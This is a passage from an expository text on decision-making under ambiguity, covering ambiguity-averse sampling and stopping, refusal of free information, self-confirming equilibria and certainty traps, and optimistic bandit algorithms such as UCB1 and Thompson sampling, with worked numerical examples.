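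The agent refuses to sample because sampling is costly. If the cost falls to a tenth, at c = 0.001, the cut-off in the table's example rises from 0.36 to 0.92, and as the cost goes to zero the agent samples at any ε below 1. Epstein and Ji suggest that their result could explain why some people in experiments ignore free chances to learn about an ambiguous urn. This explanation requires that those people bear some hidden cost, such as the effort of paying attention.

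### How much of this comes from consistency

Epstein and Ji's agent is time-consistent because its set of priors is rectangular. Making the set rectangular enlarges it, and in this problem that enlargement accounts for the whole effect of ambiguity. One possible plan is to sample until the evidence reaches a certain strength and then back the colour it favours. This plan does equally well whether the urn is red-heavy or blue-heavy, so every prior in the original set gives it the same value. An agent with the original set that could commit to a plan at the start would therefore choose the same plan as a Bayesian with even odds, whatever the value of ε. It would sample for 7.2 units on average and would never refuse to sample.

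The consistent agent behaves differently because its enlarged set contains priors under which weak evidence for either colour tends to drift back towards zero, which no single composition of the urn would produce. Whether ambiguity should lengthen sampling or prevent it therefore depends on whether one accepts the enlarged set as a guide to choice. Epstein and Schneider warned against reading that set literally.

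In a second application, Epstein and Ji consider a statistician who samples before choosing between two hypotheses. Their results bear on the common practice of checking a conclusion by repeating the analysis under many priors. If every Bayesian with a prior in the set would stop and choose the same hypothesis, the robust agent should do so too. But the robust agent may stop even when every such Bayesian would continue. With α = 1/4 in the urn problem, a Bayesian who gives the red-heavy urn any probability between 0.21 and 0.79 would sample. An agent with ε = 0.4 has priors from 0.3 to 0.7, all within that range, but refuses to sample because, unlike each Bayesian, it isn't confident about how the signal will behave.

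### An agent that changes its mind

Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, keep the original set of priors and let the agent's preferences be inconsistent over time. The agent updates prior by prior, knows that its preferences will change, and plans around the change. In one example, a theorist tries to prove a theorem. A proof arrives at a constant rate λ if the theorem is true and never arrives if it is false. The theorist pays c per unit of time and can stop at any moment to declare the theorem true or false.

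Suppose that λ = 1 and c = 0.1, and that the theorist earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Searching for a time T and then declaring the theorem false earns, on average,

1 − 0.1T if the theorem is false, and 0.9(1 − e^(−T)) if it is true.

The theorist will probably miss the proof of a true theorem if the search is short, and will waste effort on a false one if the search is long. The payoffs in the two cases are equal, at 0.79, when T is about 2.10.

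Now suppose the theorist's priors give the theorem a chance of between 0.3 and 0.7 of being true. A maxmin theorist who could commit to a plan in advance would search for 2.10 units of time and then declare the theorem false, because this plan guarantees an expected payoff of 0.79 under every prior. But after 2.10 units without a proof, the theorist will not want to stop. The updated probabilities that the theorem is true now run from 0.05 to 0.22, and for someone about to declare it false, the worst case is the highest of these. At 0.22, one more unit of searching offers roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding a proof and avoiding a wrong verdict, and lowers the payoff by only 0.1. The theorist therefore keeps searching until the highest probability falls to 0.1, at time 3.04.

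At the start, the theorist can foresee this long search and dislikes it. Under that plan, the worst case is that the theorem is probably false, and the guaranteed payoff is only 0.744. Auster and colleagues show that an agent in this position may protect itself by quitting early at random. In the example, the theorist searches for 0.30 units of time, then quits at a rate of between 0.21 and 0.24 per unit until 0.94. A theorist who has not quit by then searches without a break until 3.04. If no proof arrives, the chance of quitting between 0.30 and 0.94 is about 14 per cent.

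The theorist randomises because quitting with certainty would earn nothing if the theorem is true, and continuing to search with certainty would lose too much if it is false. The right mixture earns the same in both cases. In the window before 0.94, the theorist's worst case is about to switch from "probably false" to "probably true", and a small probability of quitting is enough to equalise the two payoffs.

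An agent modelled on Epstein and Ji's can face the same problem. It uses the lowest probability of finding a proof and the highest probability of a wrong verdict, and it follows one plan throughout. The table compares the agents by the lowest expected payoff that each one's behaviour earns under any of the original priors.

| Agent | When it gives up if no proof arrives | Lowest expected payoff |
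|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, bound to its first plan | 2.10 | 0.790 |
| Bayesian at 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.786 |
| Maxmin, time-consistent | 2.94 | 0.750 |
| Maxmin, foresees its changes of mind | 14% chance between 0.30 and 0.94, otherwise 3.04 | 0.749 |
| Maxmin, doesn't foresee them | 3.04 | 0.744 |

All three maxmin agents that cannot commit to a plan tend to search longer than the Bayesian, whether or not they are consistent. The Bayesian also does better than they do by their own worst-case standard. Randomising adds only 0.005 to what the theorist would get by letting the search continue.

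The two theories differ in ways that an observer could check. Under Epstein and Ji's theory, a given amount of evidence always leads to the same decision, while under the other, the same agent with the same evidence sometimes quits and sometimes doesn't. The agent that foresees changing its mind would also pay up to 0.04 for a binding deadline at 2.10, while the consistent agent would pay nothing because it expects to follow its plan anyway.

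Randomising works as a hedge only if the agent believes that nature cannot respond to the outcome of its coin toss. Auster and colleagues also consider an agent that fears that nature can respond, and so has no reason to randomise. With enough ambiguity, this agent still stops early at one particular point in the search, although it would be willing to search just before and just after that point.

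More ambiguity spreads out the agent's stopping times. On average, it lengthens the search when the theorem is probably false and shortens it when the theorem is more likely to be true, so the agent responds less to the real odds. In the extreme case, when the priors range from 0 to 1, the agent learns nothing from failure because the updated range is still 0 to 1. In the example, such an agent quits at a constant rate of 0.32 per unit of time, however long it has already searched.

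In the one-trial bandit problem, by contrast, a maxmin agent whose interval reached 0 never tried the new arm. Both agents follow the same rule, but the bandit agent has a safe arm, so the worst state is the one in which the new arm is bad, whatever the agent plans. The theorist has no safe verdict, because each one is wrong in one state. The worst prior therefore depends on the theorist's plan, and ambiguity gives the theorist a reason to look for proof.

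The authors suggest that their model could explain some behaviour that resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, where people persist with a project because they have already invested in it. They also cite a survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox, who found that indecisive people tend to be impulsive too. This fits the model's agent, who sometimes searches too long and sometimes quits too soon, but a correlation between two self-reported traits is weak evidence that ambiguity is involved. The model's results are more robust to changes in how evidence arrives. When it arrives gradually instead of in a single breakthrough, the agent still searches too long near the end and, if ambiguity is large and search costs are low, still quits at random in the middle.

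### Looking for a job

Job search is the opposite case, because stopping removes the ambiguity. An unemployed worker who accepts an offer knows the wage, while one who waits faces an unknown distribution of future offers. Nishimura and Ozaki (2001), in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, found that more risk in the wage distribution raises the reservation wage, the lowest offer a worker will accept, and more ambiguity about the distribution lowers it. ("Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, is another name for ambiguity.)

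A small example shows both effects. A worker with no other income receives one offer per period and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9. Accepting means keeping the job forever. The reservation wage R then satisfies

R = 9 × E[max(w − R, 0)],

where w is the next offer. If offers are 40 or 60 with equal chances, R is about 49. If they are 20 or 80 with equal chances, the average offer is the same, but R rises to about 65, because the worker can turn down the bad offers and gains from the better good ones. Now suppose that the worker knows only that the chance of an 80 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A maxmin worker uses 0.3, and R falls to about 58. Offered 60 by a family friend, the worker who knows the odds would keep looking, and the one who doesn't would take the job.

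In this job-search example, ambiguity lowers the worker's reservation wage because it makes giving up a known wage to wait for another offer less attractive. Ambiguity similarly discourages experimentation in bandits with one ambiguous arm and one safe arm. Unlike a bandit player, however, the worker learns nothing about the distribution from each offer, so the lower reservation wage reflects pessimism about future offers, not the value of information.

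### Too many boxes

Other searchers must pay to inspect each option. Economists call this Pandora's box problem, after a 1979 model by Martin Weitzman. The agent faces n closed boxes, each holding either a prize worth u or nothing. Opening a box costs c, and the agent can stop at any time, with or without a prize.

If the agent knows nothing about the boxes, its set of priors includes one under which they are all empty. A maxmin agent therefore never opens a box, however large the prize or small the cost. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, regard this result as too trivial to be useful and instead study an agent that minimises its maximum regret relative to someone who can see inside the boxes.

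With one box, the agent opens it with probability Q. If the box is empty, the agent's average regret is Qc, the expected wasted cost. If the box holds the prize, the agent's average regret is (1 − Q)(u − c). Raising Q increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the agent minimises the larger of the two by making them equal, at Q = (u − c)/u. With u = 1 and c = 0.2, the agent opens the box 80 per cent of the time.

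With more boxes, the agent can also go wrong by looking in the wrong place. Auster and Che prove that the worst case never needs more than one prize, so the problem reduces to finding a single prize among many boxes. Suppose that several boxes hold prizes and nature removes all but the one that costs least to reach. A searcher who knows what every box holds does just as well as before, while the agent does no better.

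If all the boxes cost the same, the agent that starts searching does best to open them in random order until it finds the prize or runs out. When one box holds the prize, this costs (n + 1)c/2 on average, which is (n − 1)c/2 more than going straight to it. Regret in the two cases is equal when

Qnc = (1 − Q)(u − c) + Q(n − 1)c/2,

which gives

Q = (u − c)/(u + (n − 1)c/2).

The chance that the agent starts searching therefore falls with each added box. Once (n + 1)c/2 exceeds u, searching isn't worth its average cost even for someone who knows that a prize is there, so the agent doesn't search. In this last case, its worst-case belief is that one of the boxes certainly holds the prize, and it declines to search because it doesn't know which one.

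The chance of starting also goes to zero, though more slowly, when each box independently holds a prize with the same unknown probability. The result therefore doesn't require that nature can hide a single prize. The table shows both versions for u = 1 and c = 0.2.

| Number of boxes | Chance of starting, any pattern of prizes possible | Chance of starting, independent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
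| 2 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.19 |

A Bayesian would never be put off by extra options, because it can ignore them. Auster and Che offer their result as an explanation of choice overload, the finding that people sometimes choose nothing when they have too many options, although they acknowledge that studies don't always find this. Their explanation implies that guidance should help. If some boxes clearly cost less to open than others, the agent knows where to start, and it may search more than it would if all the boxes cost less but looked alike.

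The main result assumes that the agent can commit to its search rule. Minimax regret is time-inconsistent here, because after an empty box the agent treats the remaining boxes as a new problem and worries more that there is no prize. An agent that foresees this may be more willing to start searching, to make up for the searching it will later fail to do, so an extra box can raise the chance that it starts. With enough boxes, this agent also does not start searching.

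### Free information that makes things worse

In the models discussed so far, agents refuse information because it costs too much. A maxmin agent can also refuse free information, and would even pay to avoid it.

Someone tosses a fair coin X and a second coin Y, which lands heads with unknown probability q, and tells an agent only whether the coins match. Both are heads with probability q/2 and both are tails with probability (1 − q)/2, so if they match, the probability that X is heads is q. If they don't match, it is 1 − q. An agent who thinks q could be anything from 0 to 1 starts with a probability of exactly 1/2 that X is heads, but after either announcement that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation, because the range widens whatever the agent hears.

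Suppose the agent can bet on X for a prize of 1 or take a sure 0.4. Without the announcement, the bet is worth 0.5 and the agent takes it. After either announcement, a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior values the bet at 0 and takes the 0.4. The agent anticipates this, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to hear whether the coins match. Auster and colleagues mention the known criticism that all news can be bad news under prior-by-prior updating. Their theorist avoids this problem because a proof is always good news.

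The agent objects to partial information that links a known probability to an unknown one, but it would still value learning how X landed. That would raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.7, because it could bet after heads and take the 0.4 after tails.

News of this kind is common, because any test of unknown accuracy provides it. Suppose a farmer knows that half the fields in the district suit a new seed. The new seed earns 1 in a suitable field and 0 in an unsuitable one, and the old seed earns 0.45 in either. A soil test is right with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. Without the test, the farmer plants the new seed, which earns 0.5 on average. After a favourable result, the chance that the field is suitable is between 0.4 and 0.9, and after an unfavourable one it is between 0.1 and 0.6. A maxmin farmer plants the old seed after either result, because the lowest chance is below 0.45,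 and so would pay up to 0.05 to avoid the test. A Bayesian who put the test's accuracy at 0.65, the middle of the range, would plant the new seed only after a favourable result and would pay up to 0.05 to have the test.

Epstein and Ji's agent never reacts in this way, because it knows exactly how reliable its signal is. Whether ambiguity-averse people want information therefore depends a lot on whether they trust its source. An ambiguity-averse farmer may welcome evidence from a neighbour's trial plot but turn down a report from an unfamiliar laboratory.

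A time-consistent agent still prefers not to hear the announcement. Its rectangular set for the two coins must combine the worst case after a match with the worst case after a mismatch, so the set includes a prior under which the fair coin certainly lands tails. If the agent expects the announcement, it therefore values the bet at 0 from the start. Li (2015) found more generally that a time-consistent agent is averse to partial information exactly when its one-off choices satisfy a condition called Event Complementarity, which in the common models is closely related to ambiguity aversion.

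### Is it rational to refuse?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such results undermine the whole approach. They say that the many theorists who treat Ellsberg's choices as a reasonable response to missing information must also accept what follows when the same person makes decisions over time, including aversion to free information, which most economists would call irrational. They take their standard of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves, who count a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed.

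Their other main example concerns sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) set it out in detail in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent first decides whether to pay for an investment that yields 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses between a bet that yields 10 if it is black and one that yields 10 if it is red.

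An agent with Ellsberg's preferences that hasn't invested prefers to plan on black, because the chance of winning is then exactly 1/3. An agent that has invested prefers to plan on red, because it then wins on red or yellow, with a chance of exactly 2/3. Once the agents hear that the ball isn't yellow, the investment is worthless and they face the same choice. Yet an agent that sticks to its plan bets on black if it didn't invest and on red if it did, so its bet depends on an irrelevant past expense.

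The agent could avoid this by choosing again after it sees the evidence, but its choices would then be inconsistent over time. If it doesn't foresee its changes of mind, it can end up with a plan that is worse in every case than another available plan, and if it does, it may refuse information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the typical choices in Ellsberg's experiment are an understandable mistake. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, so suspicion is sensible. People then carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn.

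Siniscalchi (2009) replies in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that these implications reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the coin example, the agent wants, before the announcement, to bet on X whatever it hears. If it could commit to that plan, the announcement would do no harm. Since it can't, it has to choose between hearing the news and keeping to the plan, and it can keep to the plan by refusing to listen. People who avoid temptations they expect to give in to reason similarly, and few would call them irrational.

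This is a good defence of the refusal, given that the agent will change its mind, but a weaker defence of the change of mind itself. The agent learns nothing about X from the announcement that the coins match unless it knows something about Y. An agent that knows nothing about Y could go on treating X as a fair coin, but prior-by-prior updating doesn't allow that. The critique is therefore strongest against maxmin choice combined with this way of updating, although it is aimed at every model that treats ambiguity aversion as a rational taste. It explicitly excludes minimax regret, so it is not aimed at Auster and Che's searcher, even though that searcher is also time-inconsistent.

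## Whether cautious learners stay ignorant in the long run

A farmer who never plants a better seed loses more than one who plants it two seasons late, because the loss recurs every season. Any learner can miss the better option permanently, with or without ambiguity aversion. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product and learns about it only from sales at the prices it charges. Even a seller with a single prior who experiments optimally has some chance of settling on the wrong price for good. The harm from ambiguity aversion is therefore the amount by which it raises that chance.

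### How often an optimal learner gives up too soon

Suppose the safe arm pays 0.5 every period. The new arm pays 1 or 0, and it pays 1 with probability 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 7/3 and each failure divides them by 7/3, so the agent needs to track only successes minus failures. Its best plan is to play the new arm until failures outnumber successes by some number k, and then return to the safe arm, where it learns nothing more. If the arm is good, the chance that this ever happens is

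(3/7)^k.

A more patient agent chooses a larger k, but k is always finite, so the chance is never zero. The table compares a Bayesian who starts with a 0.5 probability that the arm is good with a maxmin agent who puts that probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The maxmin agent again behaves like a Bayesian who starts at 0.2.

| Discount factor | Bayesian's k | Chance it misses a good arm | Maxmin agent's k | Chance it misses a good arm |
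|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% | 0 (never starts) | 100% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 8% | 1 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3% | 3 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% | 5 | 1.4% |

Ambiguity aversion makes an agent two to five times as likely to miss a good arm, which matters a lot if the agent is impatient but very little if it is patient. An ambiguity-averse agent also wastes fewer plays on a bad arm. At a discount factor of 0.99, the maxmin agent gives up on a bad arm after 7.5 plays on average, compared with 10 for the Bayesian.

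### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Such a learner ends up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent's action is the best one for a single period given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the action's outcomes. Its beliefs about other actions may be wrong, because it never takes the actions that would test them. Battigalli and Lanzani (2016), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, connect this idea to the older mathematics of optimal Bayesian learning, whose solutions converge to the same kind of state.

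Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, asked what ambiguity aversion does to these resting points. They use the smooth ambiguity model, which values an action a at

V(a) = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(m) φ(R(a, m)) ).

Here R(a, m) is the expected payoff of action a if model m is true, μ(m) is the probability the agent gives to m, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes not knowing which model is true, and as φ becomes extremely concave, the agent's choices approach those of a maxmin agent.

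Their main theorem has a short proof. An agent that has taken the same action for a long time knows its average payoff, so every model it still considers possible gives that action the same R, and V equals R whatever the shape of φ. The agent doesn't know the average payoffs of untried actions, so more ambiguity aversion can lower their V but never raise it. An agent that had no reason to switch therefore still has none after becoming more averse. Greater ambiguity aversion keeps every stable outcome and may add new ones.

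Suppose a farmer's old seed earns 0.45 per season. Two untried seeds are on sale, one for acid soil and one for alkaline, and the farmer has never had the soil tested. The right seed would earn 1 per season on average and the wrong one 0. A Bayesian must give at least one new seed a chance of 0.5 or more of being right, so would switch to it. A maxmin farmer who puts the chance of acid soil between 0.2 and 0.8 values each new seed at 0.2 and stays with the old one. The old seed keeps earning what the farmer expects, so the farmer never has a reason to switch and earns 0.55 less each season than the right seed would bring on average. With φ(x) = −exp(−λx) and even odds on the soil, the smooth model gives the same result once λ exceeds about 0.4.

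The theorem requires that agents see their own payoffs. Someone who takes a pill to prevent a rare disease may never find out whether it works, so even long use doesn't remove the ambiguity.

### When the agent values what it will learn

The farmer with two new seeds looks only one season ahead. Suppose a single harvest shows which new seed suits the soil. A maxmin farmer who also counted the following season would then try one of the new seeds, because the trial earns at least 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 over two seasons and the old seed earns 0.9. The 2015 paper describes where learning can stop, but does not establish how likely a forward-looking agent is to stop there.

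In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) study an agent that has smooth ambiguity preferences, discounts the future by a factor δ, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and foresees its own later choices. They prove that the agent still ends in a self-confirming equilibrium, provided that some model it considers possible eventually fits what it sees. The agent learns less and less from actions it keeps repeating, and eventually chooses as though only the current period mattered.

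They also find that if only one action is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion adds no stable actions, because a Bayesian with pessimistic enough beliefs about that action would avoid it too. Aversion does change how often agents with the same beliefs get stuck. Given the same luck, an averse agent settles on an action at least as early as a neutral one, and if the averse agent ends up with the best action, so does the neutral one. They call the stable but inferior outcomes "certainty traps".

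In their running example, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are yellow or green. The agent thinks the share of yellow is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. In each period it bets on black or on yellow for a prize of 1 and learns only whether it won. A neutral agent expects to win a third of the time with either colour, so it tries yellow if it cares about the future at all. With λ = 1, the first bet on yellow is worth 0.297 and a bet on black is worth 0.333, so the agent tries yellow only if δ is above about 0.35. With λ = 5, δ must be above about 0.75.

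Suppose two-thirds of the balls are yellow and δ is 0.3. The neutral agent bets on yellow once and, if it loses, which happens with probability 1/3, goes back to black forever. The agent with λ = 1 never bets on yellow, so it is certain to miss the better colour. At δ = 0.39, both agents try yellow once, and each has a 1/3 chance of getting stuck on black. In this example, a small increase in patience removes the effect of ambiguity aversion.

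An averse agent may also refuse to learn because it knows it won't act on the result. In a two-period variant, the yellow share is either 5/12 or 1/4, λ is 10, and the agent can pay a small fee to see the colour of the first ball while betting on black. Before the first draw, the agent values the second period at 0.336 if it plans to switch to yellow after seeing a yellow ball, and at 0.333 if it plans to stay with black. But once it has seen a yellow ball, it values a bet on yellow at only 0.321, which is less than the 0.333 for black. It foresees that it wouldn't switch, so it doesn't pay the fee.

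When several actions are ambiguous, caution can help an agent learn. Battigalli and colleagues give an example in which an agent can bet aggressively, bet conservatively or not bet. The aggressive bet pays 10 with probability 0.9 in a good world and 0.1 in a bad one. The conservative bet pays 5 in the good world and 4 in the bad one, so its payoff reveals which world the agent is in. Not betting pays 4.2. Suppose the agent cares only about the current period and initially considers the two worlds equally likely. If it is neutral to ambiguity, it bets aggressively, and even in the good world it has about an 11 per cent chance of hitting enough early losses to stop betting forever. If it has λ = 1, it bets conservatively, and in the good world it learns that the world is good and bets aggressively from then on. Only moderate caution helps in this way, since an agent with λ above about 3.3 doesn't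 bet at all.

A farmer who sows one strip with new seed risks little and may learn almost as much as from sowing a whole field, which is why agricultural advisers recommend trial strips. It therefore seems hasty to claim that the most informative action will rarely differ from the most ambiguous one in practice.

### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

In both papers, ambiguity aversion is a fixed trait. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets caution rise and fall with experience. The agent has several models and a belief μ over them, but fears that none is right. It values an action at

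V(a) = Σ μ(q) min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + θ R(p‖q) },

which is the multiplier formula applied to each model q and then averaged. As before, a low θ means little trust. After t periods, the agent sets

1/θ = L/(ct),

where c is a positive constant and L is a log-likelihood ratio. L measures how much better the past data fit the best unrestricted model than the best of the agent's own models. Poor predictions therefore make the agent more cautious and good ones make it less so.

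If the agent's models correctly describe the action it settles on, L/t goes to zero and the caution disappears, leaving the agent in an ordinary Bayesian self-confirming equilibrium. The farmer with two untried seeds would then eventually give up the old one, even when looking only one season ahead. As harvests kept matching expectations, caution would fade until the farmer planted whichever new seed looked likelier to suit the soil. An agent could still miss a good option because of pessimistic beliefs, as Rothschild's seller can, but not because of caution alone.

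This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the agent trusts all its models' predictions equally. Success in predicting the old seed's harvests therefore makes it trust what the models imply about the new seeds, an inference a sensible farmer might well doubt. Lanzani also studies only the fear that every model is wrong, and leaves combining that fear with ambiguity aversion over the models to later work.

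If none of the models is right, the agent's long-run behaviour depends on how strictly it judges them. An agent that is too lenient eventually treats the best-fitting model as true. An agent that is too strict, perhaps because it expects small samples to match the true odds closely, eventually becomes a maxmin agent that considers every distribution its models don't rule out. An agent that follows the formula above stays moderately cautious if its behaviour settles.

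In one of Lanzani's examples, a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and an agent considers two models, in which the chance of heads is 90 or 40 per cent. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and the agent sees every toss even when it doesn't bet. The 40 per cent model fits better, so a Bayesian ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss forever. Under the formula, caution 1/θ settles at about 0.081/c, which is enough to stop the agent from betting if c is below 0.2. The agent then avoids the loss, but it also misses the average gain of 0.2 per toss from betting on heads, because its better-fitting model favours tails.

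Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this rule nearly guarantees the agent's safe payoff and comes close to the best payoff when the models are nearly right. Rules that are always much more lenient or much more demanding fail to do one or the other in some problems. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes bandits. Lanzani reports that a sufficiently patient agent using the rule still finds the best payoff in bandits, but an impatient one may not.

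The agent may also never settle on one option. In Lanzani's monetary policy example, a central bank's models fit the results of a conservative policy well, so its caution fades and it tries a more aggressive one. That policy makes inflation more variable than the models predict, so the bank loses trust in them and returns to the conservative policy. The share of time the bank spends on each policy can settle even though it keeps switching between them. Lanzani notes that real monetary policy has gone through such cycles, although changing beliefs about the economy could produce them too. An agent with this kind of caution may therefore return to an option it has avoided for a long time.

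### Ways out of the trap

Patience makes the trap less likely, but feedback that doesn't depend on the agent's choice can remove it. Battigalli and colleagues show that if agents see their own payoffs and learn the same things whatever they choose, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which each action is the best reply to what others actually do. Someone who bets on horses, for example, sees which horse won, whichever one they backed. A farmer gets nearly the same feedback if a neighbour grows the new seed on similar soil. Battigalli and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that such feedback also leads forward-looking agents to the best action.

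Even a maxmin farmer can gain from mixing two untried seeds. Sowing half the field with each earns 0.5 per season whatever the soil, compared with 0.45 from the old seed. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives the same average, but the farmer must commit to the result beforehand, because a maxmin farmer would rather go back to the old seed once the coin has picked a new one. Battigalli and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion does not change the set of stable outcomes if agents can commit to any random device they like.

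Accidental trials can lead an agent to adopt a good arm without any commitment. In the example with the discount factors, an agent who has given up a good arm, or never started on it, might still play it by mistake in one period out of a hundred. Once these trials have produced one more success than failure, any agent in the table will choose the arm deliberately, if the cut-offs stay the same. This takes 2.5 accidental trials on average, or about 250 periods. If the arm is bad, the mistakes reduce the expected payoff by only 0.002 per period. Random trials are much less attractive where a single trial can do irreversible harm.

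Free feedback and random trials may not help an agent whose lowest prior is zero. Suppose the maxmin agent's priors that an arm is good run from 0 to 0.8, and it watches someone else's arm succeed in 700 pulls out of 1,000. A prior of one in a million would rise to almost exactly 1. But Bayes' rule leaves a prior of zero at zero, so the agent still values the arm at 0.3 and prefers the safe 0.5. It stops undervaluing the arm if it sees something that a bad arm could never produce, or if it discards priors that fit the data poorly, as happens with the narrowing credible intervals in Cohen and Treetanthiploet's example. If its lowest prior is above zero, the agent will try the arm when it is patient enough, and will make the right choice given enough free data.

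## Optimistic algorithms and what "worst case" means in statistics

The economists' optimal learner sometimes gives up on a good arm forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayesian with even odds did so 3 per cent of the time, and an agent that cares less about later periods does so at least as often. Statisticians and computer scientists usually add up regret without discounting, so they regard even a 3 per cent chance of getting stuck as a serious fault, because the expected loss grows in proportion to time. Many of the algorithms they designed to avoid it treat a poorly known arm as promising, which is the opposite of what a maxmin agent does.

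### The least a good learner must explore

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how small regret can be. They considered rules that do reasonably well on every problem, in the sense that for any fixed set of arms, regret after T plays grows more slowly than any power of T. This excludes "always play the first arm", which has no regret if the first arm is best and a great deal if it isn't. For every rule that meets the condition, regret eventually grows at least as fast as

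ln T × Σ (μ* − μ_j) / I(μ_j, μ*).

The sum covers the arms that are worse than the best one, μ_j is the mean payoff of arm j, and μ* is the mean of the best arm. I is relative entropy, which for arms that pay 1 or 0 is

I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.50 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.75. Then I(0.50, 0.75) is about 0.144, so the learner must play A about ln T/0.144 times in T plays, which is roughly 48 times in the first 1,000 plays and 96 in the first million.

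The reason is that the learner can't rule out a rival world in which A pays slightly more than B. Each pull of A makes the data more likely in the true world than in the rival one, by a factor of about e^0.144 on average. If the learner neglects A after far fewer than ln T/0.144 pulls, the combined factor is still well below T. In the rival world, the learner would then see the same misleading record and neglect A with probability well above 1/T. Neglecting A there causes regret proportional to T, so expected regret would grow like a power of T, which violates the condition. A good learner must therefore keep returning to arms that look bad, though less and less often.

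### Acting on the most favourable guess

Lai and Robbins also proposed the first rules that achieve this minimum, using upper confidence bounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the general principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner lists the environments that are consistent with its data, finds the most favourable one, and takes the action that would be best there.

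The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. After playing each arm once, the learner always plays the arm with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the arm's average payoff so far, n is the number of times the learner has played it, and t is the number of plays of all arms. The second term is a margin for error. It shrinks when the learner plays the arm and grows slowly when it doesn't, so a neglected arm eventually gets another trial.

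Optimism works because the learner tests its optimistic guesses by playing the arms. If the chosen arm is as good as its upper bound, the learner loses nothing. If it is worse, the resulting data bring the bound down. A guess that is too pessimistic isn't corrected this way, because the learner avoids that arm.

The proof makes this precise. Write Δ for the gap between a worse arm's mean and the best arm's. When UCB1 plays the worse arm, at least one of three things must be true. The best arm's average is more than a margin below its mean, or the worse arm's average is more than a margin above its mean, or the worse arm's margin is still larger than Δ/2. The first two are so unlikely that together they account for only a few plays on average, however long the learner continues. The third stops being true once the learner has played the arm 8 ln T/Δ² times. Adding up the losses over all the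 arms, regret after T plays is at most

8 Σ (ln T)/Δ_j + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_j.

The table applies both results to the arms that pay 0.50 and 0.75. The Lai–Robbins figures are approximate because the bound holds only in the limit.

| Plays | Lai–Robbins minimum regret | UCB1's guarantee | Always playing the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 222 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 443 | 250,000 |

The guarantee is excellent over a million plays, but over a thousand it is barely better than always choosing a wrong arm. UCB1 usually does better than its guarantee, though rules that aren't optimistic can also do well. Auer and colleagues compared several rules in simulations of 100,000 plays. One rule played the arm with the best average, except for random trials that became less frequent over time. It did best on almost every problem when tuned well, but much worse when tuned badly. A refined version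 of UCB1 needed no such tuning.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, explores by randomizing instead of adding a margin. The learner starts with a prior for each arm's mean and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each play, it draws one value from each arm's updated distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given its beliefs. An arm with little data has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw, so the learner keeps trying it until the data make a high draw unlikely. Regret under Thompson sampling grows at the same logarithmic rate as under UCB1.

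### One set of data, two choices

Suppose a learner has played arm A 100 times, with an average payoff of 0.50, and arm B four times, with an average of 0.75. A simple margin of error for the average of n pulls is √(ln(20)/(2n)). If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average differs from the true mean by more than this margin in a given direction is at most 5 per cent.

| | Pulls | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
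|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Arm B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.36 |

An optimist compares the upper bounds and picks B. B's upper bound of 1.36 is more than any arm can pay, so the four pulls don't rule out any high value. A pessimist compares the lower bounds and picks A, and is in effect a maxmin agent that treats every mean within the margins as possible and looks only at the current period.

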